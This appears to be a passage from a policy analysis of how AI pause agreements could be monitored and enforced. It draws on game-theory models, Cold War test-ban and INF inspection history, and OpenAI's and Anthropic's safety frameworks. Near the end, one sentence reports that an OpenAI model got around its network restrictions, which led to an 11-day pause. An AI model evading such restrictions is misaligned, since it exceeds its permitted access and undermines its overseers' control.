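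Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, points out that a player does not want to trigger a sanction that also hurts itself. In the example, a power that reported an alarm would start a two-quarter suspension and lose about 1.7 quarters' worth of compliance, so it would keep quiet. If the accused power instead had to pay its accuser 1.11, the accuser would report an alarm every quarter.

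If the payment went to an outside fund, the accuser would neither gain nor lose by reporting, so it would have no motive to misreport. But the powers would no longer get the payments back, and the value of the agreement would fall from 1 to 0.944.

Compte shows that the players can reduce this kind of waste by delaying their reports, much as an inspectorate can by holding back its results. If each power reported two quarters at a time, and an accused power forfeited its deposit only after two alarms, the agreement would be worth about 0.97, but the deposit would have to be worth more than 22 quarters of compliance.

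Rivals may also be less honest than this argument assumes. A power that cares about its lead gains whenever its rival loses money, even if that money goes to a fund, so it has a reason to invent alarms. Witnesses with no stake in the rivalry would help. Compte obtains a stronger result with at least three players, because detecting a violation may not require reports from all of them. A third country could report on two rivals without triggering a penalty against itself, although an ally of one rival would hardly be neutral.

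Real cartels have often relied on documents rather than promises. *Private Observation, Tacit Collusion and Collusion with Communication* (Mouraviev, 2006) describes producers of choline chloride, a feed additive, who met every six months to compare sales and checked the figures through a trade association. Verifiable figures make lying much harder, but prosecutors can also use records of such meetings to convict the members. In Mouraviev's model, meeting is the best choice for firms only when the fines are not too large and the firms are moderately patient. A government that shows its evidence takes a similar risk, because the evidence may reveal an informant or a method of interception.

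### A tip followed by an inspection

Nuclear inspectors can use intelligence that governments cannot publish. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency receives voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and then investigates suspect sites. A government has to tell inspectors where to look, but not how it knew. If a suspension depends only on what the inspectors find, both powers also learn of the finding at the same time.

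Suppose that the first alarm has p = 5 percent and q = 64 percent, the rates for the lowest threshold considered earlier. Inspectors then visit the site. They wrongly confirm 10 percent of false alarms and rightly confirm 80 percent of real ones. If the two stages err independently,

p = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 and q = 0.64 × 0.80 = 0.512.

The inspection raises the likelihood ratio L from 13 to 102, and the highest value of the agreement from 0.958 to 0.995. Compliant powers would face a mistaken suspension about once every 50 years instead of once every five. The inspection misses one in five of the violations that the alarm catches, but it removes nine in ten false alarms, and the second effect matters much more. The next table shows what happens when the inspection works less well.

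| Procedure | p | q | L | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone | 5% | 64% | 13 | 0.958 |
| Alarm, then independent inspection | 0.5% | 51% | 102 | 0.995 |
| Inspectors wrongly confirm half of false alarms | 2.5% | 51% | 20 | 0.974 |
| Inspectors wrongly confirm 80% of false alarms | 4% | 51% | 13 | 0.958 |
| Inspectors confirm only 20% of real alarms | 0.5% | 13% | 26 | 0.980 |
| Inspection every quarter, with or without an alarm | 10% | 80% | 8 | 0.929 |

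Alarm and inspection errors are correlated when whatever caused a false alarm also misleads the inspectors. A harmless workload with a regular cycle could trigger a power-meter alarm and then look like training to an inspector who relies on the same kind of reading. If inspectors confirm false alarms as often as real ones, their visit adds no information about whether the alarm was real. They should therefore look at different evidence, such as job records or the contents of a chip's memory, and preferably not know how strong the original alarm was.

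The accused power may also refuse the visit. If refusal brought no penalty, every violator would refuse and nothing would deter violations. Refusal could instead count as confirmation of a violation, and confirmation could bring a two-quarter suspension, in which the power loses the value of about 1.8 quarters of compliance. An innocent power would then accept a visit unless exposing its secrets would lose it more than the value of about 1.65 quarters of compliance. Above that threshold, it would always refuse, as would a violator with the same secrets, and the agreement would again rely on the alarm alone.

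An accuser can also misuse inspections. A power that is sure its rival complies has little reason to request a visit, since a mistaken confirmation would start a suspension that hurts both. But if the visit yields useful intelligence, the power may invent a suspicion every quarter to obtain it. The last row of the table shows that this is worse than having no inspections. A fine for unfounded accusations would discourage honest accusers too, because when an agreement works, every alarm is false and inspectors dismiss most of them. A quota avoids this problem, since a power with only a few visits a year will want to save them for its strongest evidence.

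### Three or seven inspections a year

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over such a quota. They wanted to ban nuclear tests, but seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* estimated that unidentified tremors might lead to as many as 100 demands for inspection a year. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the United States first asked for 20 inspections a year, about one for every five unidentified events on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union usually offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and a year later suggested two or three. TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that the United States had come down to seven by February 1963.

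The two sides even disagreed about what they had offered each other. Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, said the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told him privately that Washington would accept three inspections a year. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean (1963) denied this and said he had insisted on a number closer to eight or ten. His letter also explains why a small quota is worth less than it seems. Dean told Kuznetsov that with three inspections a year, the United States would in effect have only one, because it could never risk having none left and each use would start a debate about whether it could use the rest.

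Soviet scientists put the number of unidentified events at no more than 60 a year. If inspectors had chosen among them at random, they would have had about a 5 percent chance of catching a single secret test with three inspections, and about 11.5 percent with seven. If there had been five secret tests in a year, the chances of catching at least one would have been about 22 percent with three inspections and 45 percent with seven. In practice, inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious events and done better.

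Inspectors would rarely have mistaken an earthquake for a bomb. When false confirmations are this rare, the earlier calculations suggest that a low detection rate can be enough if the punishment is large. Moving from seven inspections to three would have required a punishment about 2.3 times as large, which may have been acceptable if the Soviet Union cared a great deal about keeping the treaty. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. Dean tied his figure to the number of unidentified events, but seismology did not require one inspection for every five of them.

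The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and they never resolved their differences. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where inspections were most needed.

### An empty tunnel and a secret missile

In 1998, American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was hiding a reactor or a reprocessing plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. Either would have broken North Korea's 1994 agreement to freeze its plutonium programme. The suspicion became public in August. North Korea denied the allegation and at one point demanded $300 million for a visit. The two governments agreed on a visit in March 1999, when Washington was also offering more food aid, and an American team entered the site in May. The team found a large, empty tunnel complex with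 no reactor or reprocessing plant.

The visit settled a private suspicion without ending the agreement, and the United States did not have to publish its intelligence. But the visit came nine months after the public accusation. A country hiding computer chips could move them much faster than that, and the share of real alarms that inspectors confirmed might then fall from 80 percent to about 20 percent. In the example, a late inspection still works better than the alarm alone if inspectors rarely accuse the innocent and the punishment is about four times as large.

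Paying for access can persuade an innocent government to reveal something it would rather hide. But if the payment more than makes up for the visit, the government gains by looking guilty and has a reason to dig more tunnels.

The dispute over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended badly. The treaty, signed in 1987, barred the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, but it did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017 and kept much of its evidence secret. Russia replied that the missile's range was below 500 kilometres and accused the United States of violating the treaty too, including with missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said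 could fire cruise missiles.

In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher. American officials stayed away, saying a static display could not show how far the missile could fly. The United States left the treaty that August.

Baker counts the INF verification system among the strongest in nuclear arms control and finds no known major failure in any of these strong systems. He notes that they detected all of the few known attempts at serious violations, such as developing a banned type of missile. The main difficulty in the INF dispute therefore came after detection, because the two governments had no procedure for turning American intelligence into a finding that Russia would have had to answer. Outsiders who couldn't see the evidence could hardly tell a true accusation based on secret sources from an invented one. NATO allies endorsed the American finding in 2018,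 which helped Washington make its case, but they were not neutral.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Khrushchev had a reason to limit inspections even if he had never planned to cheat. In his memoirs, quoted by Burr and Montford, he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." According to Daley's summary, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that a state needs enough access to judge whether a rival is complying, but that the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. This tension is worst when a state cannot monitor from outside and the permitted and forbidden work share a building, which is usually true of AI data centres.

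To include this loss in the two-stage example, suppose that a power loses secrets it values at s quarters of compliance each time inspectors visit, whether it is guilty or not. Visits then deter violations to some extent, because violators face more of them, but innocent powers also lose secrets after every false alarm. At s = 0.4, the best value of the agreement falls from 0.995 to 0.977. At s = 0.85, it is back to 0.958. At that level, a visit hurts as much as the punishment that would deter violations without any inspection, so the powers might as well punish every alarm.

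Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder to reach. He imagines a treaty under which the United States and China declare all training runs above a certain size and let monitors watch them. Software that can detect an undeclared run in the monitoring data may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the country could mobilise them. The inspected government must also consider what its rival could learn from stored data with future tools. It therefore restricts what it hands over, which leaves the other side less certain. Domestic opponents of the treaty use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which requires the access that caused the original concern.

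In the example, a small leak of secrets can outweigh a large technical improvement. If better tools halved wrongful confirmations to 5 percent and raised correct ones to 90 percent, L would rise from 102 to about 230. But the value of the agreement would rise by less than 0.003, because it was already close to 1. Compared with an old inspection that exposed no secrets, the new one would leave both powers worse off if each visit exposed secrets worth more than about 0.06 quarters of compliance, or five days. But an agreement that fails for lack of evidence could gain far more from a better monitor and could tolerate larger leaks.

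Baker is more optimistic that concerns about secrecy can be managed. Almost every state agreed to disclose where its nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He thinks that methods for inspecting AI chips without revealing the data and software on them could reduce the problem to one that nuclear negotiators managed. These methods would still need considerable development, and a laboratory may fear revealing an algorithm more than a general fears revealing the location of a missile silo, because a rival could copy the algorithm at once.

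Daley wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from other information, and to let the inspected party check what inspectors collected and kept. He calls this filterability. He cites work that reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but accepts that nobody has shown filterability could work across a whole agreement against a hostile state, which could combine the results with satellite images and its own intelligence. He therefore recommends that governments test monitoring systems together before negotiations become less flexible, measuring both what the systems detect and what they reveal. Similar work for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty took scientists two decades.

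## When one undetected violation is decisive

Most of the calculations so far assume that one missed violation cannot decide the contest. But a power that attempts a breakout expects to win before any punishment begins, so the threat of later punishment does not deter it. A secret AI programme may need less time to succeed than a nine-month wait for inspectors, like the one at Kumchang-ri, would allow.

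Suppose that a breakout takes one quarter. If the alarm sounds, both powers race for ever and get 0. If it stays silent, the violator wins for good and gets k in every quarter, compared with 1 from continued compliance. Leaving out false alarms, compliance pays only if

(1 − q)k ≤ 1.

At the example's detection rate of 0.5, the agreement deters a breakout only if victory is worth at most twice as much as compliance. With the alarm threshold of 3.9, which worked earlier despite missing 97 percent of violations, victory can be worth at most 3 percent more than compliance. Patience no longer helps, because a more patient power gives more weight to a permanent victory as well as to the agreement. Longer suspensions don't help either, because they don't affect a power that has already won.

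*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) found a similar weakness in a simulated race. Developers worked toward a prize worth 10,000, and each step was worth 4. Unsafe developers moved 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and avoided a safety cost of 1 per step, but risked a disaster that would wipe out their gains. Some developers were always safe, some were always unsafe, and some played tit for tat. More successful strategies spread by imitation. In short races, tit for tat did no better against unsafe developers than constant safety did. Both lost to unsafe developers unless the risk of disaster exceeded about 78 percent, even though universal safety would have been better for everyone at any risk above 33 percent.

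### Detection within a response window

Gan models a single decision during a planned 36-month pause in frontier development. A leading country proposes how intensively to monitor, and a follower six months behind accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to pause or secretly advance. When only one advances, true public findings of the violation arrive at an average rate of m per month. A finding helps only if it arrives within the response window of w months. The other country can then restart its own development or keep waiting.

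Each country values survival at 1 and full control of the outcome at 4. If both pause or both race, each expects half the control. If one country advances and the other does not respond, the first takes full control. A catastrophe reduces both values to zero. Developing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
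|---|---|---|---|
| It advances alone, without a response | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The chance that no finding arrives within the window is e^(−mw). The violator then gets 3.2. If a finding does arrive, the other country restarts and the violator gets 1.0. Compliance is at least as good when

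1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5, or m ≥ 0.383/w.

With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.0319, or about one finding every 31 months.

Both countries must also be willing to sign. Monitoring at a rate of m findings per month lowers each country's payoff by 27m, while the agreement raises it by 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 compared with a race. Neither country will therefore accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings per month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

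At the lowest level of monitoring that deters a breakout, the chance of detecting one in time is only 32 percent, so an attempt would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Monitoring at this level deters because the violator would be risking 1.5 for a gain of 0.7. Even at the most expensive level that both countries would accept, Gan's formulas imply that a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about 51 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. A government that signs therefore relies much more on its estimate of the rival's payoffs than on its ability to stop a breakout.

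### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up the leader's methods. Diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress at first but fades as it catches up, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

The pause freezes capability, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year at a given level of capability. If a follower breaks the agreement later, it starts from the same capability but with more chips, so it catches up faster. The following table assumes the leader can restart immediately after a finding.

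| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

By month 12, the nine-month pooled test described earlier would give its result too late. The window falls to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the agreement has no support. At month 24, enough monitoring could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race for a payoff of 1.0 than pay for the monitoring and keep 0.699. The visible gap between the two countries stays the same throughout.

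The date when support ends depends heavily on the cost of monitoring, how quickly the leader can restart, and how fast compute grows. If the leader needs two months to restart, support ends at month 10.9. It also ends then if compute doubles every three months instead of six, so a treaty that limited the growth of chip stocks, as well as their use, would therefore extend support. Halving the cost of monitoring extends support to month 31.8, when so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower caught up. Doubling the cost prevents any agreement. Gan also considers a verified promise that both countries will do the same amount of safety research, which makes the pause safer and more valuable and extends support to month 25.5.

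A September 2026 forum post, *AI breakout time: a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause*, proposes lengthening the window by stopping development at a lower level. It borrows the idea from the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. The post proposes two to three years between permitted AI and gravely dangerous AI, so that at least one year remains if the estimate is wrong. It also proposes lowering the permitted level whenever better algorithms leak. But the author thinks this may require destroying some of the strongest existing models, which would be much harder to negotiate than a freeze.

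### Rivals that are closer to equal

A follower that relies more on its own research reaches the frontier sooner, because progress from that research does not slow as the gap closes. Gan varies this reliance while keeping the follower six months behind, then considers two countries with equal capability and compute. In the equal case, a violator is ahead as soon as it starts, so the window depends on how large a lead it needs to win, which Gan measures in months of full-speed progress.

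| Rivals | Window at the start | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| Main example, 81% of initial progress from diffusion | 12.0 months | month 18.9 |
| Six months behind, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 months | month 2.5 |
| Six months behind, own research only | 6.0 months | never starts |
| Six months behind, same compute as the leader | 4.4 months | never starts |
| Equals, a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 months | never starts |
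| Equals, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 months | month 12.4 |
| Equals, an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 months | month 22.8 |

Deterring a follower that has as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The two countries could start an agreement only if monitoring became cheaper. At half the cost, the critical window is 3.45 months, which is short enough for them to start one.

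The main example also gives the leader a fixed 12-month window for its own possible breakout. This assumption is generous because the leader's chips multiply too. If the leader's breakout becomes decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, its window shrinks faster than the follower's, and the agreement ends at month 12.4.

Estimates of the actual gap between the United States and China differ. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the gap on benchmark scores shrank from 15 percent to 3 percent during 2026. The two figures are hard to compare because a benchmark percentage does not translate into months of catch-up time. In Gan's model without diffusion, a nine-month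 gap would be enough to start an agreement if the follower had half the leader's compute, but not if it had the same amount.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, but the implicit one seemed to be that a larger lead was always better. Gan's results give a reason to doubt this. A wider gap lengthens the follower's catch-up time, but it may also give the leader a better chance of controlling the outcome of a race. If the leader expects 55 percent of control instead of 50, the follower gains less from the agreement and more from breaking it, and support ends at month 10.8. At 60 percent, it ends at month 2.9.

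### Whether the other side would really restart

A timely finding deters violations only if the innocent country would act on it. In the main example it would, because its payoff is 1.0 from restarting and 0.6 from waiting. Restarting recovers half the control, which is worth 2. With a survival probability of 0.6, the expected gain is 1.2. Restarting also loses the country 0.6 through extra development and 0.2 through added risk to survival. The threat is credible as long as the gain exceeds these losses.

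If racing is dangerous enough, the threat to race in response to a violation stops being credible. With Gan's other values unchanged, if the chance of catastrophe in a race exceeded about 53 percent, the innocent country would rather keep waiting. The violator could then advance without fear of a response, and no amount of monitoring would deter it. A government that tells its public that a race would probably kill everyone may therefore strengthen the case for signing the agreement while giving people reason to doubt that it would enforce it.

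In Gan's separate simulation of AI development, a race at the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, too high for the threat to race to be credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months and the agreement has support until month 10.4. Something else would have to keep both countries from advancing during the first six months, and the model does not specify what. With a lower overall risk, where a race carries a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from pausing that support ends almost at once.

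### When findings can be false

Every finding in Gan's model is true, so innocent countries never end a pause by mistake. The following extension is an illustration and not one of Gan's results. Suppose that, if both countries comply, there is a chance f that a false finding ends the pause and sends them back to racing. The value of complying falls from 2.5 to

1.0 + 1.5(1 − f).

False findings therefore weaken the agreement twice. The countries have less to lose from a breakout, so deterrence needs more monitoring, and they gain less from signing, so they will pay for less of it. The shortest workable window becomes

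27 × ln[2.2/(1.5(1 − f))] / (1.5(1 − f)).

The dates below come from interpolating between Gan's published windows.

| Chance of a false finding | Shortest workable window | Agreement lasts until about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 months | month 19 |
| 1% | 7.1 months | month 18 |
| 5% | 8.2 months | month 13 |
| 10% | 9.8 months | month 8 |
| 15% | 11.6 months | month 1 or 2 |
| More than about 16% | more than 12 months | never starts |

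The extension assumes that the countries believe the false finding and that each then gets the full race payoff of 1.0, however late it comes. It also assumes that f is the same at every date and does not rise with the amount of monitoring. Assuming that f does not rise with monitoring is probably too optimistic, because more monitoring usually produces more false alarms. Keeping f the same at every date is too pessimistic late in the pause, when less time remains for a false finding. If false findings arrived at a steady rate that added up to 10 percent over 36 months, the agreement would last until about month 11 instead of month 8.

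The most important assumption is that false findings interrupt only compliant countries. If they were equally likely to stop a breakout in time, they would reduce the value of violating as much as the value of complying, and deterrence would need no extra monitoring. At f = 10 percent, support would then last until about month 16, and an agreement could start as long as f was below about 43 percent. The truth probably lies between these cases, because a false finding has at most 12 months to stop a breakout but can interrupt a compliant country at any time during the pause.

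The shared example fails under either assumption because its chance of a false alarm within 36 months, f, is 46 percent. To keep f below 16 percent, the false-alarm rate would have to be just under 1.5 percent per quarter. An independent inspection after each alarm, with the error rates used in the previous section, would reduce the rate to 0.5 percent and f to about 6 percent. Ignoring violations that inspectors wrongly dismissed, the agreement would then last until about month 12. But if the inspection took a month, it would shorten the response window by a month, and support would end around month 9.

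### How much rests on the chosen payoffs

Small changes to Gan's illustrative payoffs change the dates a lot. If the payoff from a successful breakout were 4.0 instead of 3.2, the critical window would be about 12.5 months and no agreement could start. At 2.8, the window would be 3.3 months and the agreement would last almost to the end of the pause. Two governments that disagreed only about how much the other wanted to win could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same treaty. The claim that the window shrinks as compute grows is much more robust than any of the dates.

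The model also covers only one round of decisions, with no renewal or renegotiation. Gan suggests that repeated renewal could make agreement easier because the countries would have more future benefits to protect. But a predictable end to support creates a problem like that of a known last round. If both governments can calculate that support will end at month 18.9, then at month 17 neither should expect the full benefits of a 36-month pause, and each may prefer to break away first. Gan's calculation omits this effect because it holds the value of cooperation fixed at every review. A scheduled restart before the critical date could reduce the problem, though the countries would have to agree on what followed the restart.

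### Whether a small lead would last

In the model, a follower wins once it passes the frozen leader. In Gan's simulation of development, a follower that advances throughout the 36-month pause does overtake the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead before then.

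*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive during a rapid intelligence explosion, when AI systems speed up the research that improves them. A few months might then separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has likewise suggested that a country could turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage.

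Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead would be decisive. Very advanced AI might dominate today's systems without dominating systems only slightly behind it. They suggest that a country might need AI at, say, level 30 while its rival's was at level 15. Such a lead is hard to build if frontier progress has diminishing returns, and a rival can close the gap by training on the leader's outputs, stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres. Military strength may also depend on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to manufacture. They accept that an intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms could produce a large lead, and treat the question as open.

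*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) sets a high bar for a decisive military advantage, requiring that the leader's AI undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that a lead in AI erodes much faster than advocates of a race assume, and cites DeepSeek's success in matching a leading American model at a far lower reported training cost.

If leads fade, later punishment can again deter a breakout. A successful one-quarter breakout might, for example, bring three times the value of compliance until the rival catches up, after which both race forever. With δ = 0.95 and q = 0.5, the threat of that race deters the breakout if the lead would last at most 21 quarters, or about five years. Even an alarm that misses 97 percent of violations is enough if the lead would last at most two years. If the lead were permanent, neither alarm would deter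 the breakout.

Han and colleagues found the same change in their simulated races. When the final prize was so distant that the gains from each step mattered more, safe developers and those who played tit for tat displaced the unsafe ones. Tit for tat did especially well against unsafe developers when outside detection was poor, because retaliation then punished them instead.

Most evidence that leads erode comes from companies that sell access to their models, which lets rivals study and copy them. A government attempting a breakout would keep its model secret, so its lead might last longer. Theft could shorten that lead, but it could also help the violator. A follower that stole the leader's best model before breaking the agreement would start level with the leader and skip most of the catch-up time that the leader's response depends on.

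A government that wrongly expects a short lead to be decisive will still be tempted to break out, so beliefs may matter as much as the facts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, and that confidence in the possibility of superintelligence encourages racing. Moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational under a wider range of conditions. An agreement may therefore survive without proof that small leads fade, as long as neither government is confident that a small lead would let it win.

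## Trigger clauses in AI company pledges and draft treaties

An agreement needs a written rule for what happens after a suspected breach. To work as a trigger strategy, the rule must specify what each party promises, which signal the others watch, how bad the signal must be, who judges it, how the others respond, and how everyone returns to compliance. AI companies have published safety policies that take account of their rivals' conduct, and researchers have drafted plans for governments. Most of these documents cover the promised conduct in far more detail than the response to a breach.

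### OpenAI's clause on its rivals

OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) not to release a model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field, for example by being able to help novices make known biological weapons, until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For "Critical" capability, the next level, it also requires safeguards during development.

Under one clause, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in a field if another company develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership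 decides, and a board committee provides oversight. The clause sets no date or condition for restoring the original safeguards and gives the rival no chance to contest the finding.

This is a unilateral escape clause rather than a trigger strategy. It allows but does not require OpenAI to relax its own commitments, and it doesn't threaten rivals with a loss to keep them to a shared pledge. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

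A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the advisory group assesses whether a release has sufficient safeguards, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and the requirement to announce a change does not apply to that assessment.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI still used it on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, to rate its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity. In May, OpenAI had also published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. That document has no clause about rivals, but it leaves the older framework in force.

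### The clause in the shared example

Suppose that OpenAI and one rival have both promised adequate safeguards and face the same payoffs as the two powers. The false-alarm rate p is now the chance per quarter that OpenAI mistakenly confirms a lapse, and the detection rate q is the chance that it confirms a real one. The clause doesn't set either rate or the length of the response.

The clause also doesn't specify how far OpenAI would lower its safeguards. Let r be the fraction of the gap between OpenAI's safeguards and the rival's that OpenAI would close, so that r = 0 means no change and r = 1 means matching the rival. The clause requires r to be less than 1. If payoffs change in proportion to r, a violating rival earns 1.5(1 − r) per quarter after OpenAI responds, compared with 1 under mutual compliance. If r is below one third, the rival gains by violating even if OpenAI detects the violation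 immediately and never restores its safeguards.

Suppose OpenAI responds by relaxing its safeguards halfway. The rival would then earn 0.75 per quarter by violating and 0.25 by keeping its own safeguards, so it would violate for as long as the response lasted. The table shows how many quarters the response must last to deter the first violation when δ = 0.95 and g = 0.5.

| p | q | OpenAI matches the rival | OpenAI goes halfway |
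|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 2 | 7 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 3 | 17 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 7 | none |

A standard as strict as "rigorous confirmation" probably belongs in the lower rows, where OpenAI makes few false findings but misses most real lapses. A halfway response would then have to last more than four years, or it would fail.

The temptation to break a pledge is also uncertain. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, which is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, adds roughly 20 percent to the computation required. A rival that skipped similar monitoring could use that computation to develop its models faster.

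A false finding would hurt OpenAI most. Once OpenAI had lowered its safeguards halfway, the innocent rival would do better to drop its own. The rival's quarterly payoff would fall from 1 to 0.75, and OpenAI's from 1 to −0.25. The rival's response would also make the finding true, so a later review would appear to confirm that OpenAI had been right. With no date for restoring safeguards and no way for the rival to appeal, both companies could keep their safeguards down indefinitely.

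OpenAI applies a much lower standard of evidence to its own models. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out. A false alarm delays OpenAI and leads it to add safeguards, but gives no other company a reason to relax its safeguards. If a model reaches the Critical level, the *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This rule has a threshold, a response and a condition for resuming development, but it is not a trigger strategy because it doesn't depend on anyone else's conduct.

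OpenAI's pause in September 2026 did not depend on a rival's conduct either. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got around its network restrictions. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the pause put OpenAI at some competitive disadvantage, and that the company did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

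### Anthropic's conditional commitments

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

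A competitor's distance behind Anthropic is poor evidence of whether it keeps its safety promises. A careful competitor could release Anthropic from a pause just by catching up, while a reckless one far behind could not, so this provision is also an escape clause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people responsible for the change points out that earlier versions of the policy already allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones, but accepts that Anthropic had given people the impression that it was binding itself to pause.

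Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates the protections it plans to provide whatever others do from a stricter set that it recommends for the whole industry. It has also made commitments aimed at following the stricter set when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

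These commitments come closest to a trigger strategy, since Anthropic's restraint depends on that of its competitors. But in the trigger strategies discussed so far, the parties comply from the start and stop after bad news, whereas Anthropic's stricter commitments take effect only after good news. If two companies followed this rule literally, each would wait to see the other comply, and neither would start. Better monitoring would not help, because each would correctly see that the other was still waiting. They would need an agreed starting date, or a regulator that required both to begin. Anthropic itself thinks the best way to apply its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

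Confidence is also harder to maintain as the number of companies grows. Suppose Anthropic has five competitors, all of which comply, and each quarter the evidence about each one has an independent 5 percent chance of being too weak. Anthropic would be confident about all five in only 77 percent of quarters. If it dropped the stricter protections in the other 23 percent, its competitors might lose confidence in turn.

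The table classifies the main provisions.

| Provision | What sets it off | Response | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause on rivals | OpenAI confirms that a rival lacks comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards | Escape clause |
| OpenAI's rule for Critical models | OpenAI finds that its own model has reached the level | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Neither |
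| Anthropic's condition on pausing | Anthropic lacks a significant lead | Anthropic does not pause | Escape clause |
| Anthropic's competitor-contingent commitments | Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers comply | Anthropic aims to follow the same recommendations | Close to a trigger strategy |

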